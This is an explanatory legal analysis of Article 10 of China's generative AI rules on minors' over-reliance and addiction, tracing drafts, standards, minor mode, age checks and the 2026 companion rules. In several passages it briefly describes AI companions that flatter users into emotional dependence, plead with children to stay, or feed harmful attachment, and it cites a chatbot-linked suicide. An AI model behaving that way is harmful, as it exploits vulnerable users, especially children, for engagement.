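# Article 10 of China's Generative AI Measures: Preventing Minors' Over-Reliance and Addiction

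## What Article 10 says and how its wording was settled

Article 10 is a single sentence in China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which regulate chatbots, image generators and other systems that produce content on request. Companies that offer such services to the public must state whom and what the services are for, guide users towards informed and lawful use, and take effective measures to prevent over-reliance or addiction among minors (people under 18).

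Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The heads of the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator and four ministries (education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security) also signed the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023). *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) calls the Interim Measures the first binding instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and adopted the text internally on 23 May, less than two weeks later.

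Under Article 2, the rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that uses a model only for its own staff, or a university that develops one without releasing it. The April draft had also covered research and development, and *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, attributes the later exclusion to public comments. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer these services, including through a programming interface. Under that definition, a company that sells access to its model and a company that builds a public app on top of it are both providers, and Article 10 does not divide the duty between them.

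### The three clauses

The first clause obliges providers to specify and publish the 适用人群、场合、用途 of their service. English translations differ slightly on the first item, 适用人群. China Law Translate's version, which the document database AGORA reproduces as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has "user groups". *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), apparently a machine translation of the CAC's web page, has "applicable groups". The second is clumsier but more accurate, because 适用 means "suited to". Providers must say whom the service is suitable for, rather than who uses it.

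The wording does not exempt a company from Article 10's other requirements if it declares its chatbot unsuitable for minors. The clause on addiction covers minor users (未成年人用户) rather than services meant for minors, so it still applies to a fifteen-year-old using a service nominally for adults.

The second clause requires providers to guide all users towards a "scientific and rational understanding" (科学理性认识) of the technology and towards using it in accordance with law (依法使用). AGORA's English text omits "rational", which the translation of the CAC page includes. In official Chinese usage, "scientific" means well-informed. The clause does not specify how providers should deliver this guidance, but possible methods include a help page or a notice at first login.

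The next clause requires providers to take 有效措施 (effective measures) to 防范 minors' 过度依赖 (excessive reliance) and 沉迷 (addiction). Both English versions translate 防范 as "prevent", but "guard against" is closer, because the duty is to take precautions, and a single addicted teenager does not by itself prove a breach. "Addiction" is also a somewhat strong translation of 沉迷, the everyday word for losing oneself in something. The clinical term is 成瘾, so the clause does not seem to require a diagnosis.

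Article 22 defines three terms, but not "over-reliance" or "addiction", which are different harms. *关于基础教育中过度依赖生成式人工智能规制的建议*, a policy brief from Liaoning University (Li and Kang, 2025), describes over-reliance among schoolchildren as a threat to higher-order thinking. A pupil who spends ten minutes an evening having a chatbot do all the homework is over-reliant on any ordinary reading, but not addicted, and a limit on hours would not address the problem.

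### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April draft, and Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the Chinese texts of the draft and the final version side by side. The differences that bear on Article 10 are these:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
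|---|---|---|
| Protected from over-reliance and addiction | Users (用户) | Minor users (未成年人用户) |
| Standard for the measures | Appropriate (适当) | Effective (有效) |
| Object of the reliance or addiction | Generated content (生成内容) | Generative AI services |
| Duty to guide users | In Article 18, about generated content | In Article 10, about the technology |

Limiting the anti-addiction duty to minors has the clearest legal effect of the changes. A provider that does nothing about an adult's dependence on its chatbot would have breached the draft but does not breach the final Article 10. Providers must still guide adult users, and Article 4 forbids endangering other people's physical or mental health, but a regulator worried about a dependent adult would have to rely on that general ban.

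The change from "appropriate" to "effective" measures may be more a stock phrase than a deliberate test of results. It appears to tighten the requirement, because a provider could defend a small pop-up warning as appropriate to a small risk, while "effective" lets the regulator ask whether the warning works. But the drafters used the same phrase in several places, and not always to tighten. The draft of Article 7 required providers to guarantee that training data were true and accurate, and the final text requires only effective measures to improve them, which Duan and colleagues read as a relaxation. Article 10 also doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness, whether by hours of use or anything else.

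The change from "generated content" to "services" widens the duty. The earlier wording fits a teenager who cannot stop reading machine-written stories, but it is awkward for one who has grown attached to a chatbot's persona, because that attachment comes from the conversation itself. Under the word "services", a regulator can look at output and also at design features such as notifications, characters that remember the user, and the absence of any stopping point.

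Draft Article 18 required providers to guide users towards 科学认识和理性使用 (scientific understanding and rational use) of generated content. The final Article 10 uses nearly the same words in a different order, with "rational" now describing understanding and "lawful" describing use. Cai labels Article 10 only as "adjusted" and marks a deletion at Article 18, but the overlap suggests that the sentence was almost certainly moved from one to the other. The final text omits the draft's references to harming other people's image and reputation, commercial hype and improper marketing. The duty is now shorter and covers more, but "lawful use" includes those examples only so far as other law already forbids them.

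There is no record of why the drafters dropped adults. Officials answering reporters in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* restated the duty towards minors and gave no reason for the change. Writing about the revision as a whole, Zou and Zhang report that the final version limited its scope and reduced providers' obligations after feedback during the consultation, and Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a heavily controlling draft that turned sharply towards innovation. Relief for industry would explain the narrowing to minors but not the word "services", which gives providers more to guard against.

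Two deletions elsewhere in the text also matter to minors. Draft Article 9 would have required users to supply real identity information, but the final version does not. Duan and colleagues suggest that the drafters saw less need for this rule in services that converse and do not publish, and that identity checks were hard to carry out through programming interfaces. Other rules may still require real names for some services. The revision that confined the duty to minors therefore also removed the most direct way to identify them. The drafters also deleted a ban in draft Article 11 on profiling users from their inputs and usage. That ban would have made it harder to guess users' ages or detect dependence from their behaviour.

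### The gaming precedent

The legal concept of 沉迷 (addiction) comes from video game regulation. Rules from 2019 limited under-18s to 1.5 hours of online play on ordinary days and three hours on holidays (World Economic Forum, *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?*, 2021). They also barred play between 10 pm and 8 am and capped monthly spending (NPR, *In China, kids are limited to playing video games*, 2021). In August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays, and told companies to refuse anyone who had not registered under a real name (Xinhua, *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors*, 2021). This reduced the permitted time in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. China Daily's *防止未成年人沉迷网络游戏 国家出手了*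 (2021) described the target of the notice as 过度使用甚至沉迷, "excessive use or even addiction", which is close to the pair of harms in Article 10. The Interim Measures refer to excessive reliance rather than excessive use, and they set no time limits. Liu's law journal article *从限制到调控* (2025) traces the "minor mode" now common in Chinese apps, which restricts what under-18s can do, back to these gaming controls.

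### Sanctions and legal bases

In the first of Article 21's two steps, the authorities apply any penalty that a statute or State Council regulation already sets for the conduct. The article lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, as well as "other" laws and administrative regulations.

Where no higher law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures allow the authorities to warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service concerned. In those cases, the draft also allowed termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at the time, very roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars), but the final text dropped both. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) presents the change as a preference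 for guiding providers to correct themselves first, though this is the consultancy's interpretation, not a statement from the drafters.

Removing the fine hardly matters for a large company, because 100,000 yuan is trivial compared with the cost of taking a popular chatbot offline, and the regulator can still suspend the service. The fine would have mattered more to a small developer. The main effect of the revision is that the Interim Measures on their own no longer give the regulator a penalty between an order to correct and a suspension. Police penalties and criminal liability remain for conduct punishable under other laws, but a weak anti-addiction feature would not normally lead to either.

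Much therefore depends on whether a higher law covers minors' addiction to AI services, and the list of legal bases in Article 1 does little to settle this. It names the same four laws as Article 21, none of them concerned mainly with children. The Minors Protection Law is missing, although it already had a chapter on online protection, and Article 10 is the only one of the 24 articles that mentions minors. The omission does not exclude that law, because both lists are open-ended, but it suggests that child protection was a secondary concern in 2023. Article 1 of the 2026 rules on human-like AI services does name the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Those regulations took effect only in January 2024, so the drafters of the Interim Measures could not have relied on them.

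### Is the duty too vague to enforce?

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, dismiss this part of the 2023 rules as a "vague call to combat AI addiction" with no details and no follow-up enforcement. Li and Kang complained in 2025 that no legislation dealt directly with improper use of generative AI in schools and that the CAC and other authorities supervised it too little. Liu observed the same year that most AI applications, in China and abroad, still had no special protection for minors. A clear duty and an insistent regulator should have led to some such protections within two years.

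The defence is that the drafters meant the text to be general. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" supervision of generative AI, by category and grade, and Article 16 directs the competent departments to write the corresponding rules or guidelines. Duan and colleagues predicted in July 2023, the day after publication, that the Interim Measures would serve as a kind of basic law for the field, with regulators and standards bodies adding detail and imposing stricter rules on particular high-risk uses. Zou and Zhang write that Chinese regulators often use "interim" measures to try out an approach before they commit to higher-level law. Even Singer and Sheehan describe general rules followed by technical standards as the normal Chinese method, though they say it can turn out well or badly.

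The prediction has gradually proved correct. A first set of technical security requirements for generative AI came in February 2024. On 31 October 2025, more than two years after Article 10 took effect, the industry association CSAC issued guidelines specifically for services offered to minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025). The rules on human-like AI followed in 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, describes them as a supplement to the existing framework that fills a gap on emotional dependency. None of this was guaranteed in 2023, because Article 16 sets no deadline and does not mention minors.

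Some parts of Article 10 are also vaguer than others. The disclosure clause is enforceable as it stands, because anyone can check whether a provider has published the intended users and purposes of its service. A chatbot with no measures for minors violates the third clause however "effective" is read, so the regulator could order a correction without defining the word. The harder case is a provider that has taken some measure, such as adding a usage reminder or a parental switch. The provider cannot tell in advance from Article 10 whether the measure is enough, and an official who thinks it too weak has no standard to cite.

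## How standards and child-protection rules give "effective measures" a meaning

Since January 2024, other documents have filled in detail that Article 10 lacks by describing measures that providers can take and officials can check. These documents range from a binding regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, to a voluntary guideline that technology companies helped write.

### The Minors Online Regulations

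The State Council's Regulations on the Protection of Minors Online (*未成年人网络保护条例*, 2023) (Minors Online Regulations) took effect on 1 January 2024 and devote a chapter to internet addiction. Under Article 42, providers of online products and services must run an anti-addiction system and must not offer minors anything that induces addiction. They must also promptly change content, functions and rules that could cause addiction, and report publicly on their anti-addiction work every year. The term "online products and services" is broad enough to cover any public chatbot.

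For chatbots, the duty to change functions probably matters most. For example, a companion character might message a child who has not opened the app for a day. A provider who learns that this function keeps children hooked has to change it. The yearly report is a weaker tool because the article does not specify any figures it must contain. A company could describe its features in the report and leave out how many minors use them.

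Under Article 56, the authorities order a correction, issue a warning and confiscate illegal gains. They also fine the company 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or one to ten times the illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan. The responsible managers are each fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the business, close the website or revoke licences. As the article is worded, the fine comes with the first order, so the regulator does not have to wait for the company to refuse.

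Article 21 of the Interim Measures defers to such penalties, so the fine that the drafters removed in July 2023 has in effect returned at ten times the size, but only for addiction. Article 42 does not mention over-reliance, so a provider whose chatbot merely does pupils' homework still risks only the weaker sanctions of the Interim Measures. The Regulations don't define addiction either. They define only "smart terminal product", which means phones, computers and similar devices.

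Article 43 requires some providers to build a minor mode that adjusts hours, functions and content to the user's age and lets guardians manage time, permissions and spending. It lists online games, livestreaming, audio and video, and social networking, but not generative AI. The list ends in 等 ("and so on"), which usually leaves a Chinese statutory list open. A companion app with a public feed of user-made characters looks a lot like social networking, but a plain question-and-answer assistant doesn't, so its provider has a decent argument that the article doesn't apply. Article 44, on spending caps for minors, uses the same list, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers generative AI.

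The government's own account was broader. A summary of an October 2023 press briefing, reposted by the Zhengzhou government, lists minor mode among the duties of online product and service providers in general. But a briefing is not law, so the safer conclusion is that every public chatbot needs an anti-addiction system, while only some are clearly required to build a minor mode.

Article 20 adds heavier duties for platforms with a very large number of minor users or a significant influence on minors. They must regularly assess their effect on minors, offer a minor mode or a minors' zone, and set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. A serious failure to carry out the assessments can lead to a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The article leaves the CAC and other departments to decide how to identify such platforms.

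### Minor mode and its time limits

On 15 November 2024, the CAC issued guidelines on building minor mode, effective the same day, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录 2024年11月* (2025). In a question-and-answer text published with a Xinhua report (2024), officials described them as a guiding document for makers of mobile devices, apps and app stores. Fang, Wu and Yang (2026), researchers at Beijing Normal University, write that minor mode began with platforms' own experiments and gradually became an institutional requirement.

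The industry association CSAC summarised the guidelines in an appendix to its own guidelines on generative AI for minors. In minor mode, the default recommended limit on total phone use is one hour a day for users under 16 and two hours for those aged 16 or 17. The phone reminds the user to rest after 30 minutes of continuous use and blocks use between 10 pm and 6 am. Parents can waive the daily limits and the night-time block. Leaving the mode or resetting the phone requires a parent's approval, and the child cannot get round the limits by changing the phone's clock.

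The draft was stricter for young children. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Development of Minor Mode on the Mobile Internet* (2023), published for comment that August, set a separate 40-minute limit for children under 8, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. CSAC's summary of the final version lists a single default for everyone under 16.

These limits apply to the phone as a whole, so time spent on a chatbot counts toward the same hour as games and videos. CSAC's summary gives no time limit for individual apps. According to the summary, apps should sort content by age, with boundaries at 3, 8, 12, 16 and 18, block private messages from strangers by default, and change features that encourage addiction.

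The phone's limits don't apply to basic communication, education and other necessary apps, or to any app a parent chooses to exempt. A chatbot marketed as a study aid could plausibly count as an education app, which would let a child use it without limit, even though over-reliance is most likely when children use chatbots to study.

The content rules also fit chatbots badly. Liu explains that most platforms fill their minor mode from a "white list" of items that staff have already vetted. This works for videos, but a chatbot writes its answer in a private conversation after the child asks, so staff cannot vet it beforehand. Providers have to rely on the design and testing of the model instead. Liu doubts that minor mode should simply carry over to AI, since many children already avoid it elsewhere by using adult accounts.

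In April 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a practice guide on minor mode (TC260-PG-20253A) that added more technical detail, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The guide, too, concerns the mobile internet in general.

### Two routes in the safety standards

The same committee, known as TC260, had already turned Article 10 into specific requirements for generative AI in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), published on 29 February 2024. If a service is suitable for minors, its provider must let guardians set anti-addiction measures, must not sell minors paid services beyond their legal capacity to buy, and must actively display content that is good for their physical and mental health. If the service is not suitable, the provider must take "technical or management measures" to keep minors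 from using it.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Cybersecurity Technology* in English translation (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. Clause 6.1 keeps both routes and adds an example of anti-addiction measures, "such as limiting usage time". Clause 6.2 places the disclosure required by Article 10 somewhere prominent, such as the homepage, or in the documentation if the provider sells access through a programming interface.

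Appendix B describes how an assessor can check these requirements. For a service open to minors, the assessor looks at the interface to see whether guardians can set anti-addiction measures and whether beneficial content appears. If the service charges money, the assessor also checks for a mechanism that reviews what it sells to minors. For any other service, the assessor checks whether the provider has adopted measures to keep minors out. The service complies with clause 6.1 only if it passes every applicable item.

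These checks confirm that a measure exists but don't test whether it works. Other parts of the same appendix set numerical thresholds. The assessor puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model and expects at least 90% of the answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The appendix sets no comparable figure for minors. The assessor does not count how many minors get past the barrier of an adult service, or measure whether children use a chatbot less once their parents have set a limit. Addiction and over-reliance are not among the 31 risks either, although one entry, on endangering another person's physical or mental health, could perhaps cover severe cases.

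The route for minors also depends entirely on guardians. A provider passes if parents can set a time limit, even if no parent sets one.

### How filing gives a recommended standard force

The "T" in GB/T stands for 推荐 (recommended), so a company that departs from such a standard does not break the law by that alone. The standard has practical force because of filing, the registration that many public AI services must complete before launch. According to CSAC's guidelines, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people files with the local CAC office, while one that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration.

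TC260's 2024 document says that a provider that files should assess itself against every provision of the safety requirements, or hire someone to do it, and submit the report. For each provision, the report must record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with supporting material or reasons. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report, so named individuals would have signed any false statement it made about child protection.

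A provider that departs from a provision can argue that its own method achieves the same safety effect, but it must prove that the method is effective. This is the closest the standards come to testing whether a measure is "effective" under Article 10, and it applies only to providers that depart from a provision.

If a service fails the provisions on minors, the overall conclusion becomes "partially met". The document does not say what the regulator should do with such a report, so rejection is not automatic. Still, a company waiting for permission to launch has good reason to follow the checklist. GB/T 45654 does not instruct companies to submit a report, but its introduction lists supporting filing among its purposes, and it requires a new in-house assessment after important model updates. The pressure to comply is probably strongest before launch. Georgetown University's Center for Security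 and Emerging Technology published an English translation, whose editors question how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

### The industry guidelines of 2025

CSAC's guidelines (T/CSAC 023-2025), in effect since 1 December 2025, are the most detailed document but have the least legal force. They are a group standard, which an association issues and companies adopt voluntarily, and most of the advice uses 宜 ("should"). The drafters included ByteDance's Douyin, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the chatbot developer MiniMax, the children's smartwatch maker Xiaotiancai, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the Beijing Internet Court and several universities. Liu and Fang, two of the academics who write about minor mode's weaknesses, are also listed as individual drafters.

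The guidelines go further than the national standard in several places, even though companies that must follow rules have an interest in keeping them light. One example is the definition of a generative AI service "for minors", which covers a service if very many of its users are minors or if it may significantly affect them. The wording comes almost directly from Article 20 of the Minors Online Regulations. A company therefore cannot take its chatbot out of the category by calling it a product for adults. However, the guidelines don't put a number on "very many".

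To find out who is a minor, a provider can check a phone number or identity card, or ask for a date of birth, an age bracket or whether the user is a minor. The guidelines list these methods as acceptable without ranking them, even though any child can tick a box saying they are an adult. They also encourage providers to recognise minors automatically from other signals, within the limits of data protection law. The national identity system for video games cannot be used for other services.

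To prevent addiction, the guidelines advise providers to vary what their algorithms recommend, add time reminders and limits to immersive services, revise features that could cause addiction, and make the controls harder to bypass. The guidelines also advise providers to assess the risks of letting minors create their own AI agents or use AI companions outside minor mode, and to restrict those functions "appropriately". This is useful because most other protections start only when somebody switches minor mode on, but "appropriately" gives providers a lot of discretion.

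The advice for very young children is that voice-controlled devices made for those under 8 should not use generative AI at all. That would rule out a talking toy or watch that generates its own answers, and it is the closest any of these documents comes to an age ban.

The guidelines also warn of emotional attachment and declining cognitive ability. They suggest adapting prompts, interfaces and generated results to each age group to avoid "excessive technological dependence" (过度技术依赖), though they don't explain how. A homework mode that gives hints and holds back the full solution would be one way, but no provision requires or recommends one.

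### One chatbot, two declarations

Suppose a company has built a general chatbot and must declare which users it is suitable for. It could choose everyone aged 14 and over, or adults only.

| | Suitable from age 14 | Adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Suitable users, situations and uses; the chatbot's limitations; the models used; the personal information collected | The same, with adults as the suitable users |
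| Report | Yearly public report on anti-addiction work | The same, since Article 42 has no exception for adult services |
| Build | Guardian controls such as a time limit; a review of paid services; active display of beneficial content | A technical or management measure that keeps under-18s out |
| Prove at assessment | Controls and content visible in the interface; a review mechanism if it charges money | That the measure exists |

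In both cases the company must also explain why generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field where it offers the service.

The company chose 14 because the Personal Information Protection Law requires a guardian's consent to process the data of a child under 14, and classes all such data as sensitive. Starting at 14 lets the company avoid asking parents for consent, as long as younger children stay away. Clause 6.1 does not address this, because it treats a service as either suitable or unsuitable for minors as a whole. The company would pass the assessment with no barrier at 14, but it would break data protection law if a twelve-year-old signed up without a parent's consent.

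Declaring a service adults-only is easier on paper but harder to carry out. It replaces three features with one measure, and "management measures" is loose enough that an assessor might accept a sentence in the user agreement and a button to confirm that the user is 18. But a company that seriously intends to keep minors out has to identify every minor among its users, whereas one that admits users aged 14 and over can wait for parents to come forward.

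An untrue declaration does little to protect the company. If a third of its users were secondary school pupils, the regulator could fairly call the 18-plus button ineffective, and the company would have no guardian controls to cite in its defence.

### Checking age without collecting too much

Both versions depend on information about users' ages, but Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that can identify a user. CSAC's guidelines recommend identity checks and, a few pages later, repeat these bans almost word for word.

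The conflict depends partly on what "necessary" means. The Personal Information Protection Law allows a company to process data without consent where this is necessary to perform a legal duty, and protecting minors from addiction is a legal duty. Asking for a birth year and month easily meets that test, but scanning the face of every adult who uses the service for office work probably does not. Similarly, the Minors Online Regulations bar a provider from refusing a minor the basic functions of its service because the minor or a guardian declines unnecessary processing.

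The Regulations require minors to provide their real identities when they use information-publishing, instant-messaging and similar services. A chatbot used for private conversation isn't obviously one of these services, but an app where users publish their own characters might be.

Collecting more data doesn't guarantee that a service identifies the user correctly, either. Liu points out that children commonly use accounts tied to a parent's phone number, or share an account with a parent, so the registered identity often belongs to an adult who isn't the one typing. Parental consent has the same weakness. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, one method in a national standard is to ask the child for a guardian's phone number and send a message there for the guardian to answer. A child who has the parent's phone can answer it instead.

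Inferring age from behaviour is more promising technically, and Liu thinks chatbots can do it better than other apps because their conversations are so personal. Article 11 no longer forbids such profiling, but a company that analyses conversations to identify children is already processing their data. If a user is under 14, the company needs a guardian's consent before it knows the user's age, which gives a cautious provider a reason not to try to identify minors. Liu proposes a legal exception to the consent rule for processing that serves only to identify and protect minors, with limits on purpose and regular evaluation.

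A new audit requirement may strengthen that reason. On 29 December 2025 the CAC told everyone who processes minors' personal information to submit a compliance audit every year, with the first due by the end of January 2026. Han Kun's data compliance team notes in *国家网信办启动未成年人个人信息保护合规审计报送* (2026) that the duty applies to any company that actually handles such data, whatever its size. A provider that never asks users' ages can convince itself that it handles no such data and doesn't need to submit an audit.

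A signal from the phone would avoid much of this. The parent sets the child's age once, the phone signals to each app that minor mode is on, and the chatbot adjusts without using an identity card or old conversations. CSAC's guidelines recommend this kind of link between devices, apps and app stores. It needs the least data of any of the methods, but it doesn't protect a child who uses a shared computer or whose family never turned the mode on. Liu finds that parents' interest in minor mode is not yet widespread.

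## The 2026 rules on AI companions and the draft on minors' internet use

The technical standards rely heavily on parents to switch protections on. Two 2026 instruments shift more of that work to providers. On 10 April the CAC issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services (the Companion Measures), jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. They took effect on 15 July. On 18 September the CAC published a draft State Council regulation on minors' internet use (the 2026 draft provisions), which would extend some of the same duties to other online services and raise the fines.

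### Which services count as companions

Article 2 of the Companion Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, covers AI services that imitate a natural person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. This interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, image, audio or video. The rules exclude customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

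The first draft was broader. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (CAC, 2025), published on 27 December 2025, applied to any service that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people. It had no list of exclusions and did not use the word "sustained". Jia and Long (2026), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, observed that "emotional interaction" might need further definition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, published an analysis arguing that the effect of the rules would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

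The final wording seems aimed at AI companions. *AI拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also written for Han Kun, treats continuity as the dividing line between a single customer service chat and long-term companionship.

The exclusions depend on what a service does, so calling a product educational is not enough to exclude it. If the tutor in a homework app remembers a child's worries and comforts her every evening, the app probably falls under the Companion Measures. But the text sets no threshold for how much comfort, or how many evenings, would make the interaction "sustained".

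### Duties towards users of any age

Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 of the Companion Measures bars providers from offering services whose goal is to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Both articles cover adults as well as minors, so for companion services they restore much of the protection that the drafters of the 2023 Interim Measures removed when they limited the anti-addiction duty to minors.

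Article 18 adds two kinds of reminder. When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must tell the user, by pop-up or another prominent means, that the content comes from an AI. Each time a user passes two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind them about the time, in the conversation or in a pop-up. Latham & Watkins tie the two-hour reminder to users who already show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence with no such condition.

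The second reading makes the rule much easier to apply, because software can count hours more reliably than it can recognise dependence. The rule is still a light measure, since the user can dismiss the reminder and carry on, and a child who chats for 110 minutes before school and another 110 minutes after it never sees one. The December draft required providers to remind users to pause, while the final text only requires them to remind users to watch the time.

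Under Article 19, providers must end the session promptly when a user asks to leave and must not prolong the conversation. A character that pleads with a child to stay would break this rule.

Article 13 sets more demanding duties for crises. A provider that notices extreme mood swings must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces serious financial loss, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To make this possible, Article 12 has providers ask for the user's age and the necessary contact details in the service agreement. The December draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm. The final text drops that requirement, which would have obliged even small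 companies to keep staff on call.

Providers must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when they launch a companion service or add a companion function to an existing one, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Article 22). The assessment covers users' ages, their hours of use and the protections for minors, so it gives officials figures that the yearly anti-addiction report under the Minors Online Regulations does not have to include. Article 25 requires app stores to check that a companion app has completed its assessment and to reject or remove apps that break the rules.

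### What minors may use, and with whose consent

Article 14 prohibits providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other "virtual intimate relationships", even with a parent's consent. Providers need the consent of a parent or other guardian to offer any other human-like interaction service to a child under 14. The December draft did not ban virtual intimate relationships for minors, and it allowed emotional companionship for a minor of any age whose guardian gave explicit consent.

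| Service and user | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual relative or partner, any minor | Guardian's consent | Banned |
| Other AI companion, under 14 | Guardian's consent | Guardian's consent |
| Other AI companion, 14 to 17 | Guardian's consent | No consent required |

The revision is therefore stricter on romantic and family roles but more lenient on other companions for older teenagers. For example, the final text lets a sixteen-year-old talk to an AI friend without the parental consent that the draft would have required.

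The Companion Measures do not define "intimate relationship". A virtual boyfriend or mother is clearly prohibited, and a virtual pet is probably acceptable. A "best friend" who tells a lonely child every night that nobody else understands him is harder to classify. Even if the role is lawful, that behaviour could break Article 8.

All companion services must also have a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The provider must take effective measures to identify minors, and then switch them to minor mode or take other measures under national rules. It must also give users a way to appeal. Unlike the technical standards, Article 14 requires the provider to act even if no parent does.

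Supporters of the ban argue mainly from child development. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said in CCTV News' *视频丨未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026) that virtual relationships may deprive adolescents of the chance to learn to empathize, negotiate and handle conflict. Duan, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI that is always patient and positive may weaken users' social skills and change what they expect of other people. These reasons are plausible, but they apply almost as well to the AI friend that a fourteen-year-old may now use without a parent's consent.

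Some evidence supports the broader concern. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, cite an experiment published in *Science* in 2026 which suggests that sycophantic AI answers can affect people's willingness to repair relationships. This finding supports Article 8's ban on pandering to users more directly than it supports an age limit on virtual partners. Dong and Wang also cite the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a character on the US platform Character.AI. One case cannot show how common such harm is, but it explains why the rules emphasize crises so heavily.

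The regulators also see benefits in AI companions. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a CAC official acknowledged the benefits of AI in education and elderly care while pointing to concerns about mental well-being. Article 6 encourages providers to expand human-like services in caring for children and keeping older people company. The state wants this market to grow, apart from the roles it has banned.

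Where no higher law sets a penalty, Article 30 follows the two steps of the Interim Measures but gives the authorities more options. They can order the provider to correct the violation and also require it to suspend new registrations or related services. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. The December draft contained no fines of its own.

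### Where Article 10 still stands alone

A companion app that generates text for the public is also a generative AI service, so its provider must comply with both the Companion Measures and Article 10 of the Interim Measures. The Companion Measures supply much of the detail on addiction that Article 10 lacks. For example, a provider that offers a virtual girlfriend to a fifteen-year-old would struggle to show that it had taken the "effective measures" Article 10 requires.

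Article 10 applies to homework helpers that only explain and solve problems, writing assistants, ordinary image generators and customer service bots, but the Companion Measures do not. Providers of these services therefore do not have to give two-hour reminders, contact a parent in a crisis or build a minor mode under the Companion Measures, though the Minors Online Regulations still require an anti-addiction system.

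The Companion Measures mention excessive dependence but apply only to emotional services, so the regulation of over-reliance on AI for schoolwork has changed little since 2023.

General assistants are the hardest services to classify under the rules. The same chatbot may explain a chemistry problem and console a teenager, and a user can ask it to play a boyfriend even if the company never advertised that role. The assessment duty in Article 22 covers companion functions added to existing services, which suggests that one feature can bring a general assistant at least partly under the rules. Article 22 does not settle whether the rules apply to an assistant that becomes a companion only because of how a particular user talks to it.

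### The dispute over definitions

Dong and Wang describe the Companion Measures as China's first dedicated rules for these services and credit them with establishing a basic framework. Their main criticism is that the term "emotional interaction" remains abstract, so low-risk, functional services could face strict regulation. That would raise companies' costs and divert officials' attention from the services most likely to cause dependence.

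The exclusions in Article 2 partly address this complaint. But they are circular in borderline cases, because an education app is exempt only if it involves no sustained emotional interaction, the disputed term. Dong and Wang propose four signs of such interaction: repeated interaction with the same user, responses tailored to that user's history, emotional support that goes beyond a task, and a purpose other than completing a task. A service would not need to show all four.

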